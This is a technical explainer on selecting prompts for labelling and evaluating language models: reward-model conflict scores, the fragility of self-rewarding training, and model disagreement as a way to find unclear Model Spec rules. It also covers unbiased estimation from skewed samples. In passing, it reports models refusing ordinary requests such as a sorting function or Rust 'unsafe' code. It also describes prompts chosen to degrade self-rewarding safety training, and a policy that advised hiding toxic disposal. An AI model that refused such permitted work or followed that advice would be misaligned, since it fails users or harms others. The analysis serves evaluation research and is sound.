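Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for conflict between the reward model and the starting policy. Their method, SHF-CAS, samples several responses to each prompt and ranks them twice, by reward and by the policy's probability of writing them. If C pairs of responses are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

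agreement = (C − D) / (C + D).

With eight responses there are 28 pairs. If 10 agree and 18 disagree, the result is −0.29. SHF-CAS keeps prompts whose agreement is below a threshold and calculates a conflict score for each response:

conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log probability|.

Reward and log probability are both standardised within each prompt, so a response two standard deviations above average in reward and one below average in log probability has a conflict score of 3. If a prompt's average conflict score exceeds a second threshold, δ, all its responses are sent for labelling. When the budget is short, the prompts with the most conflict take priority.

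In the safety experiment, the researchers deliberately left gaps in each model's training. They trained the policy on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one category in common. In one conflict, the policy wrote advice on hiding the disposal of toxic chemicals, and the reward model gave it a high score. Neither model had trained on environmental harm.

The table compares SHF-CAS with the same number of randomly chosen cases. A stronger reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

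| Task | δ | Random cases | SHF-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

SHF-CAS did better in every comparison. Without any new labels, the scores were 3.92 for safety and −2.32 for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues conclude that concentrating on stronger conflicts works better. But a higher δ leaves fewer cases to label, and the policies trained on random cases also did better at the highest δ. Fewer random labels should not help, so something else probably differed between the runs, or chance had a large effect.

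The conflict score may also partly measure length. A long response usually has a low total probability, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will seem to conflict with the policy. SHF-CAS also treats agreement between the policy and the reward model as a sign of safety, so it won't select a flattering answer that the policy often writes and the reward model scores highly.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-4o as the labeller. On the safety task, scores improved but slightly more conflict remained, and they suggest that GPT-4o applied a different standard of safety. A developer who changes labellers may change the standard by accident.

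### Prompts on which a model doubts its own judgement

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, study language models that grade their own answers and train on the grades. One of their rules selects prompts by the judge's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the judge gives to a positive verdict on an answer, then

uncertainty = 4p(1 − p).

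This value is 1 when p is 50% and 0.36 when p is 90%. The rule averages it over several answers to each prompt and selects the prompts with the highest averages.

Zhu and colleagues designed the rule to stress-test this kind of training by finding prompts that would damage it. The rule did no more damage at any stage than a version that used GPT-5 to find prompts where the model's own grades were most often wrong. After three rounds of training on the GPT-5 version's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable answers to 74.5% of safety prompts, compared with 92.2% when it trained on ordinary prompts.

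Letting the judge change along with the policy caused much of the damage. In a separate experiment, the researchers corrupted the first round of grades so that only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5. Over the next two rounds, the share of acceptable answers fell by 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by 0.1 points when they froze it.

A developer who uses this rule should therefore get the labels from a source other than the uncertain judge. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether training benefits more from outside labels on these prompts than on random ones. Like the score margin, the formula measures total uncertainty, and a confident mistake with p at 99% scores only 0.04.

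Comparing a model's grades with outside labels can also show when its self-grading has become unreliable. On a full evaluation, the model's grades agreed with the outside labels 91.1% of the time after ordinary training and 74.4% after training on the damaging prompts. Samples of just 32 labels gave average estimates of 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points.

### Strange prompts and likely prompts

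A rule that selects only for unfamiliarity will favour the strangest text in the pool. Suppose 0.2% of prompts mix Tagalog and English, and the reward model misranks the responses to 36% of them. Suppose also that one prompt in a million is random typing, on which the reward model does no better than chance. In a million prompts, the mixed-language ones produce 720 errors and the random typing produces half an error on average. The random typing may still be much further from the training data, in which case the rule would favour it.

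To avoid wasting labels on such text, a developer can draw the pool from recent conversations, group similar prompts, and label mainly from groups that are both unfamiliar and common. Test prompts are a poor guide to how common a group is, because they can differ greatly from real traffic. UGDA's influence filter similarly discards uncertain cases that would not help with the validation examples. But if those examples come from before the chatbot had users in Manila, the filter may discard the new users' prompts as irrelevant.

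Current frequency is a worse guide to which responses need labels than to which prompts do, because training can make a rare response common if the reward model scores it highly. Adv-RM therefore searches for such responses in advance. Some rare prompts, such as the message about a suicide plan, also deserve more labels than their frequency suggests.

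## How does disagreement between models expose gaps in written rules?

If a written rule has two reasonable readings, people and judges will apply it differently, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn a mixture of the two readings. More labels won't help until the developer finds the rule and rewrites it.

OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Developers use such documents in training, for example by having a judge grade responses against them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) look for unclear rules by sending the same difficult request to many chatbots and noting where their answers diverge. This is query by committee with finished chatbots as the committee. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models suggests too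 few labels, but disagreement among chatbots trained to follow the same document may mean that the document doesn't settle the question.

### From a pair of values to a disagreement score

Zhang and colleagues built the requests from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", which an earlier study had extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. Most of the values are good in themselves, so the difficulty comes from combining them. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs and had a language model write a user request for each, where any answer has to trade one value against the other. The model then rewrote each request twice, strongly favouring a different value each time. After dropping refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios. They split the writing about equally among Claude 4 Opus,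 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, because each has its own style and tends towards different topics.

One scenario pairs task adherence with business optimisation. A user has a board presentation in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models answered the scenarios: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Judges often give inconsistent results when asked directly for a number, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a small rubric for each request, with seven short answering strategies for each value, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour). A judge then matched each response to the nearest strategy.

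The disagreement score for a request is

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores.

Suppose five models answer the cloud request. Three write the paragraph as asked, and two insist on caveats.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adherence | 6, 6, 5, 2, 1 | 4.0 | √(22 / 5) ≈ 2.10 |
| Business optimisation | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | √(1.2 / 5) ≈ 0.49 |

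D is 2.10. An average of the two standard deviations would be only 1.3, although the models clearly behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues count a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A score that high means at least two models are three or more points apart, for example one neutral and one extremely in favour. With twelve models, a three-point gap is enough only if the models split evenly, such as six scoring 2 and six scoring 5, which gives a D of exactly 1.5. A single dissenter among twelve reaches the threshold only by scoring 6 when the other eleven score 0, or 0 when they score 6. Among five models, a dissenter four points from the rest is enough.

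### Keeping the selected scenarios varied

If models disagree about a request from a parent who has been offered a demanding job, they will probably disagree about fifty variations of it. A developer who read only the highest-scoring requests could therefore see the same problem fifty times. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues convert each request to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

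They then use k-center selection, which starts from a random request and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything already chosen. They stop when the next request is within a distance of 0.4 of a chosen one, which leaves about 300,000 requests. Requests 0.4 apart usually share a topic but may still be treated differently. The evidence for this cut-off is thin. It rests partly on a few sample pairs, and the paper uses the same pair, about race and crime statistics, as its example for distances of both 0.5 and 0.3.

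The weighted version multiplies distance by disagreement and stops when the product falls to 0.8. A request with a disagreement score of 2 needs a distance of only 0.4 to reach that threshold, compared with 0.8 for a score of 1. The method therefore selects more densely where the models disagree more, and among similar requests it favours the most divisive. It left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five from OpenAI.

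The researchers preferred k-center selection to methods such as k-means because it keeps outliers. This suits a diagnostic set, but the resulting mix of topics does not reflect what users ask.

### When all five models fail

To test whether disagreement points to faults in the rules, Zhang and colleagues needed models that share a set of written rules. They used the five OpenAI models because OpenAI's Model Spec was then the only detailed public document of its kind. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole Model Spec, a request and one response, and marked the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous.

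The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from each group.

| | All scenarios | High disagreement, twelve models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

One model's failure is weak evidence of a gap in the rules. If another model gave an acceptable answer to the same request, the rules allowed one, and the developer should probably retrain the model that failed. We should also expect somewhat more single failures when models disagree, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one than five similar answers.

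When all five OpenAI models fail a scenario, the rules themselves may be at fault. The more approaches the models try, the more likely it should be that one is acceptable, so if judges reject them all, there may be no answer that satisfies the document as they read it. Zhang and colleagues also grouped scenarios by how much the models disagreed, and the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest band of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest.

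The figures in the table support a more modest conclusion than the paper draws. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random group (1.1 out of 23.9) and 6.2% of the OpenAI disagreement group (5.1 out of 82.1). With samples of this size, that difference could be due to chance. Disagreement seems mainly to find requests that are hard to answer acceptably, and the compliance check picks out the few that every model fails. The filter still saves a lot of checking, because to collect 50 cases that all five models fail, a developer would have to check about 1,000 scenarios from the disagreement group or about 4,500 random ones.

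### When the judges disagree

The number of failures depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the highest band, all five models fail in 9.7% of scenarios, but this rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail a response.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Two judges agreed on average 72% of the time, which sounds better than it is. Judges who flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

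kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

The judges' agreement score of 0.42 is moderate, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their verdicts are therefore a poor basis for stating how often OpenAI's models break the rules. But developers can look for unclear rules in the cases where the judges disagreed. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to different readings of the Model Spec.

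In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The accuracy rule would need to specify whether an omission the user requested counts as an error.

In another case, a model used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loan applications. o3 classified the response as financial advice and failed it for lacking a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet classified it as an educational example. The rule needs to distinguish more clearly between explaining a financial process and advising someone.

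The judges also split over a refusal to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the model push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disapproved, citing an exception for transforming text the user supplies. Both passages are in the document, but the judges disagreed about which should take priority. No judge was stricter in every case, since Claude 4 Sonnet was the lenient judge on loans but the strict one on the curriculum.

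Some disagreement between judges is noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) found that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. That judge was checking database conversions, a very different task, but if the Model Spec judges were equally unstable, one judge run twice would disagree with itself on 16% of responses, compared with 28% for two different judges. A developer should therefore run each judge several times before editing the rules. Two judges that consistently give opposite verdicts are much better evidence of an unclear rule than two whose verdicts change between runs.

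Judges can also disagree because they lack information. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can reliably recognise flattery from one response, because praise for a business plan, for example, may be sincere. Rewording the criterion would not have solved this problem, so their judge also sees new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores whether the substance of the answer has changed.

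### From a flagged case to a clearer rule

The five OpenAI models disagreed on how to handle one request for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research, and all five failed. Complying broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". Zhang and colleagues call this a logical contradiction in the document.

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, which did have a tie-break. It gives each rule a level of authority, and a model facing a conflict between two rules at the top level, then called "platform", should default to inaction. They describe both sides of this conflict as platform-level, so refusing should have been acceptable. The gap is narrower than a contradiction, because the section on safety limits did not list the risk in question and a reader can't tell whether a safety rule applied at all. The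 judges also seem not to have treated the tie-break as decisive. A developer could fix this by naming the risk, or by adding two similar requests to the document, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse.

Another case involved the vague term "objective". When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another left the matter to the market. The judges failed both for not taking an objective point of view. Any recommendation on such a question favours some value, so the rule has to define objectivity in terms a model can act on. It might require the model to name the main considerations on each side before recommending anything, or to accept the user's stated goal and advise on how to reach it. The disagreement doesn't show which policy is better.

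A case can also expose a gap in the rules when every response passes. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some went on to suggest safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all five. If a rule only separates permitted from forbidden answers, training on it doesn't favour the more useful ones. Adding an example of the better refusal, or a criterion that rewards safe alternatives, would fix this. *Chasing the Tail* addresses the same weakness in rubrics by repeatedly comparing a rubric's two top-scoring responses and then rewriting the rubric.

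Gaebler and colleagues developed clearer criteria on a larger scale by having Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric. They then checked it several times for missing behaviours, overlaps, ambiguous scoring and criteria that a judge couldn't assess. The final rubric has 329 items. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate items, because on a single scale the best answer would fall in the middle and a higher score wouldn't always mean a better answer. Each item also covers cases where it doesn't apply, so a plain factual answer isn't marked down for containing no criticism.

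### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec since the version that Zhang and colleagues tested. The first, from September 2025, matches their findings most closely. It replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which is intended to make answers near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. This change bears directly on the self-defence case, but it came out a month before the study, so it can't have been a response to the published paper.

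The September update also split the top level of authority in two and renamed the higher one "root". Under OpenAI's October 2025 version, a model still defaults to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which may help with some disputes about accuracy. The notes also mention clarifications to the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking, but they describe no new rule for when good intentions outweigh a possible risk or for what counts as objective on an ethical question, and they don't mention the study. Because the notes are summaries, they may omit smaller changes to those passages.

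OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the same kind of fault, ambiguities that lead to different behaviour under different reasonable readings, among the usual reasons for updating the Spec. It also recommends stating conflicts between rules openly and resolving them. For example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule to be warm, and the Spec resolves this by asking for politeness but ruling out white lies. OpenAI includes only a few examples in the Spec, usually difficult prompts near the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. It uses a separate set of test scenarios to check, among other things, whether models interpret the rules as intended.

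Disagreement between models can show that a rule leaves a question open, but people have to settle it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Their views largely matched OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company adopted some changes where they did not.

### Disagreement with other causes

Models may also disagree when the rules are clear. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus, so rewriting the constitution would not have helped. When a user asked for code using "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the Rust programming language, smaller models answered but larger ones refused, probably because of the word itself.

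A lone outlier is usually a reason to look at that model first, while an even split among models trained on the same document is better evidence of a gap in the document. Zhang and colleagues call a response an outlier if it scores at least four points away from at least nine of the other eleven models. Many outliers were plain misbehaviour or excess caution. For example, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris when an undecided voter asked whom to support, and some Claude models wouldn't simply write a short sorting function for a student's assignment.

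The scenarios themselves can create disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. If forced to choose, the same models would have appeared to have firm priorities. The requests in the Model Spec study allow free-form answers, so they don't force a choice in the same way. But many put strong pressure on the model, as when the user presenting to the board forbids any caveats, and some of the variation may come from that pressure tipping weak preferences one way or the other. A developer can remove the phrase that creates the pressure and see whether the models still disagree.

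The study does not include the most useful test, which is to rewrite a rule and see whether disagreement falls. Testing this on the models' own answers could require retraining, but a developer can easily test it on the judges by giving them the old and new wording and comparing their agreement on new scenarios of the same kind. Agreement on the scenarios that prompted the edit would prove little, since the new wording may cover those cases explicitly.

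### Faults on which the models agree

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges marked all five refusals as failures. Zhang and colleagues agree with the judges, because the Model Spec asks models to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion and lists a tobacco company's business plan as an acceptable response. The comparison is weak because a tobacco business plan need not contain anything false, while this essay would have to argue against strong evidence. But whether the models or the judges were wrong, a search for disagreement between models would have missed this case because all five refused.

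Selecting scenarios for disagreement among OpenAI models probably misses more than half of the cases in which all five models fail. If all five fail in 1.1% of scenarios, the roughly 300,000 distinct scenarios contain about 3,300 such cases, while the 26,295 selected for disagreement contain about 1,300. The comparison is rough because the two groups were thinned differently.

Models from one company can share a mistake, as can reward models with a common origin. Adding other companies' models makes a shared mistake less likely, but disagreement may then only reflect the companies' different policies. The scenarios also have gaps. Their values come from conversations with Claude, and the models that wrote them refused many requests on dangerous topics, so few scenarios cover serious biological or chemical risks.

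*SpecEval* (2025) audits a model without relying on disagreement between chatbots. It compares the model's answers with its maker's published rules and with the verdicts of models acting as judges. Zhang and colleagues note that it mostly tests one principle at a time, so it is better at finding models that break a clear rule than at finding rules that conflict. Neither *SpecEval* nor comparing chatbots replaces having people read a random sample of the responses on which the models agree.

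## How can a deliberately skewed sample give an unbiased score?

A sample with too many hard prompts exaggerates how often a model fails. But if the developer drew the prompts at random and knows how likely each one was to be drawn, they can correct for this with simple arithmetic. They can then use the same labels to find faults and measure how common they are.

### Inverse-probability weighting

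Suppose a pool contains 1,000 prompts. The model fails on 40% of the 100 hard ones and on 2% of the 900 easy ones. That makes 40 + 18 = 58 failures, so the true failure rate is 5.8%. The developer can tell the hard prompts from the easy ones, but doesn't know which responses are failures until somebody grades them.

The developer draws 50 prompts at random from each group. On average, 20 of the hard ones and one of the easy ones fail, which gives a raw failure rate of 21%. To correct this, the developer must give less weight to prompts that were more likely to be picked. Each hard prompt had a 50 in 100 chance of being picked, so it stands for two prompts in the pool. Each easy prompt had a 50 in 900 chance, so it stands for 18. The weighted total is 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 5.8%.

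This method is inverse-probability weighting, and its standard formula is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × sum over graded cases of y / π,

where N is the size of the pool, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the case ends up in the sample. A case with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times when the sample includes it and not at all when it doesn't, so on average it counts once, like every other case.

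The method requires selecting cases at random with known probabilities, and every case must have some chance of selection. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that if a rule never picks some cases, the estimate falls short by their share of the total loss. A developer who drew only hard prompts would get 4.0% on average, however many labels they bought, because the 18 easy failures could never appear. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) requires a chance of selection only for cases that might fail, which is a slightly looser condition, but nobody knows in advance which cases are certain to pass.

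Many rules for choosing what to label break this condition because they take only the top-ranked cases. Weighting can't correct such a sample, since lower-ranked cases had no chance of selection.

### How to divide the labels

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one sample. Its typical error depends on how the developer divides the labels between the groups, which statisticians call strata. If stratum h contains N_h prompts, fails at rate p_h and receives m_h labels, then

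standard error = √( sum of (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / m_h ).

The table applies this to 100 labels in the example, treating the draws as independent.

| Method | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Failures found, on average | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole pool | about 10 | about 90 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 10 | 90 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Neyman allocation | 28 | 72 | 12.6 | 1.75 |
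| Even split | 50 | 50 | 21 | 1.9 |
| Mostly hard prompts | 90 | 10 | 36.2 | 4.0 |

Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of labels. It divides the labels among strata in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is 49 for the hard prompts and 126 for the easy ones, so 28 of the 100 labels go to hard prompts and 72 to easy ones. The easy group gets more labels because it is nine times as large, although each easy prompt is less informative. A random sample of the whole pool would need about 178 labels to be as precise.

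The even split is nearly as precise and finds about two thirds more failures, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who wants to repair the model as well as score it.

The last row shows how a heavily skewed sample can go wrong. Each of the ten sampled easy prompts stands for 90, so each failure among them adds nine percentage points to the estimate. The estimate still averages 5.8% over many samples, but the developer draws only one. About 82% of samples contain no easy failure and give an estimate of about 4%. Most of the others contain one and give about 13%.

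Drawing part of the sample at random from the whole pool is a simple way to keep the weights bounded. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses this technique, called defensive sampling. If half the labels follow the 90/10 rule and half go to random prompts, the overall split is 50/50, and the standard error falls from 4.0 points to 1.9.

### LURE

The Horvitz-Thompson formula needs each case's overall chance of selection, which is hard to calculate if every new grade changes what the developer picks next. Farquhar and colleagues' levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, needs only the probability of each pick at the moment it was made:

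estimate = (1 / M) × sum of v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 ).

Here M is the number of labels, m is the pick's position in the sequence, and q_m is the developer's probability of picking that case from those still unlabelled. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, or any other measure of error.

Before pick m, N − m + 1 cases remain, so under uniform sampling each has a probability of 1 / (N − m + 1). The term in brackets is then 1 − 1 = 0, so every weight equals 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. The weights also all equal 1 when M = N, because the developer has labelled the whole pool.

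Suppose instead that the rule makes each hard prompt in the pool of 1,000 ten times as likely to be picked as each easy one. On the first of 100 picks, a hard prompt would get a weight of 0.27 and an easy one 1.81. The word "levelled" refers to a correction for the order in which cases are picked. A simpler version of the estimator lacks this correction, so the first of 100 uniformly chosen cases would get a weight of 1.10 and the last 0.90, purely because of their order.

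To use LURE with a rule that always takes the top-ranked case, Farquhar and colleagues also suggest occasionally picking a case at random instead. This makes the estimate unbiased, but most of the labels can end up having little effect on it. When one pick in ten is random, the first pick gets a weight of about 0.1 if it is the top-ranked case and about 9 otherwise, so roughly ten of the 100 labels determine nearly the whole score. Their other suggestion, turning the ranking scores into smoothly varying probabilities, can avoid this.

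The correction matters more for measuring a model than for training one. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their weights while training neural networks, removing the bias often did not help and was sometimes harmful. So a developer can reasonably train a reward model on a diagnostic set without weights and still use weights to calculate a failure rate from the same labels.

### How a surrogate model sets the probabilities

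If the developer could pick each case with probability exactly proportional to its loss, each loss multiplied by its weight would be the same, and a single label would give the exact score. But that would require knowing the losses in advance. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates them using a surrogate model, a second model that predicts the correct answer to each case. If the surrogate gives the tested model's answer a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.3. A poor surrogate makes the score estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every case keeps some chance of selection.

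The best surrogate is not always the most accurate one. In one of Kossen and colleagues' image-classification tests, using a neural network's own uncertainty to choose its test cases worked worse than random sampling. The network was confident about some of its mistakes, so this method rarely picked them. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked best as the surrogate because it made different mistakes from the network. On larger image datasets, with groups of neural networks as surrogates, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling.

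These probabilities should reflect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A pair on which people are evenly split is a poor choice for training, but it still counts towards the error rate that a test measures. Kossen and colleagues found that sampling by epistemic uncertainty alone worked worse for testing than sampling by total uncertainty.

For pass-or-fail grades, picking prompts in proportion to their expected loss favors likely failures too heavily. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which is √p for a failure probability p. In the example, a surrogate that predicted the two failure rates exactly would pick each hard prompt 20 times as often as each easy one under the first rule, and about 4.5 times as often under the second. With 100 independent draws, the standard error would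 be 2.3 points under the first rule, no better than random sampling, and 1.8 points under the second.

### Active testing on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to do this for language models. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it stays the same throughout. It can also be much smaller than the model under test. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 selected useful test cases for the 70-billion-parameter version.

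Berrada and colleagues ran their main experiments on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with up to 400 labels. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. LURE's squared error was typically 25% to 50% lower than that of random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. Under random sampling, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so at the median LURE would need about a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

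The method failed on SST-2, the film-review task, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target, because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 136 reviews on which the target had the highest losses and found that 67% were mislabelled. After they removed these reviews from the pool of 10,000, active testing worked again.

A few wrong labels did so much damage because of the weights. A strong surrogate predicts with near certainty that a glowing review is positive, so the review's expected loss is almost zero and it gets a tiny chance of selection. If the recorded label is "negative", the target's loss is enormous, and it is multiplied by a large weight. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well on the same task, perhaps because its predictions were less confident. A developer should check the grades with the largest weighted losses before trusting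 the score.

A developer who runs active testing once also needs to know how far off the result might be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the weighted losses they already have and measuring how much the average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimate's expected squared error contained the true value 88% of the time, and around 94% in most runs once there were at least 100 labels. The method therefore usually estimates its own precision well, but these figures don't measure how often an interval around a failure rate would contain the real rate.

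Resampling also can't reveal kinds of failure that the sample missed. In the example with 90 hard prompts and ten easy ones, a sample with no easy failures would typically give an interval of about 3% to 5%, which excludes the true rate of 5.8%. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive intervals for LURE with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows large, and it requires every case to have at least some minimum probability of being selected.

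### Why LURE lost on generated answers

In a classification task, the surrogate's probabilities for a few fixed labels show how unsure it is. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and GPT-5.4 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions came from four benchmarks covering academic subjects, graduate-level science and images.

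They first tried LURE with selection based on the surrogate's average uncertainty about each next token. It didn't beat uniform sampling on any of the benchmarks. One reason is that a model can be unsure how to word an answer while being sure what the answer is. They therefore switched to semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The surrogate answers each question ten times, the program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and

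semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of P × log P),

where P is a group's share of the probability. If seven answers conclude A, two conclude B and one concludes C, the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits, whatever words they use. If all ten conclude A, it is zero.

LURE with semantic entropy didn't beat uniform sampling on any benchmark either, so Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the weights. Suppose the surrogate is confident about a question and gives it a twentieth of the average chance of selection. If that question is the first of 100 picks from a pool of 1,000, its weight is about 18. A failure on a typical question adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, but a failure on this one adds about 18. Most samples contain no such failure and give estimates that are somewhat too low, while a few give estimates that are far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate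 (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns of the same problem for very rare failures.

Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches between surrogate and target were systematic. They may be especially harmful when questions are selected in proportion to semantic entropy. Ten answers to a question often agree completely, which leaves that question little or no chance of being selected, even though the larger model may get it wrong.

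Their own method uses the surrogate only to sort questions into strata and divide the labels. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four equal groups from low entropy to high. The number of labels for a stratum is proportional to

N_h × ( √(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75 ),

where c_h is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with the most common one. This is Neyman's formula with c_h in place of the unknown success rate, plus a constant. The program then picks questions at random within each stratum, and the final score weights each stratum by its size.

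The constant is a main reason the weights don't become extreme. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as another. All the questions in a stratum have the same chance of being picked, so a question for which the surrogate's prediction is badly wrong gets no more weight than the others in its stratum.

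The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the surrogate has to generate about 120,000 answers to save 74 labels, which is worthwhile only if labels are expensive.

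A better division of labels among the strata would improve the estimate only slightly. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's, compared with 82.8% for a version given the true spread of results in each stratum. Larger gains would require strata that separate failures from successes more cleanly. The study used only benchmarks whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't show how well the method works for advice or essays, where the grades themselves are uncertain.

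*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) builds strata from the tested model's internal states. It chooses cases within each stratum by a fixed rule instead of at random, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### Other tests of skewed sampling

Other experiments also favour strata over individual weights. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing 200 test cases for 17 models that classify computer code. The table gives results for one task, finding code that its own programmers had marked as needing improvement. Every method except random sampling used the same signal, which is high when an example lies close to training examples of a different class.

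| Method | Typical error, in points | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.4 | 80 |
| Strata spread across the range of the signal | 2.1 | 80 |
| Strata, with more labels where failures seem common or uncertain | 4.0 | 126 |
| Strata picked by total risk | 5.3 | 115 |
| Individual cases picked by risk | 13.2 | 119 |

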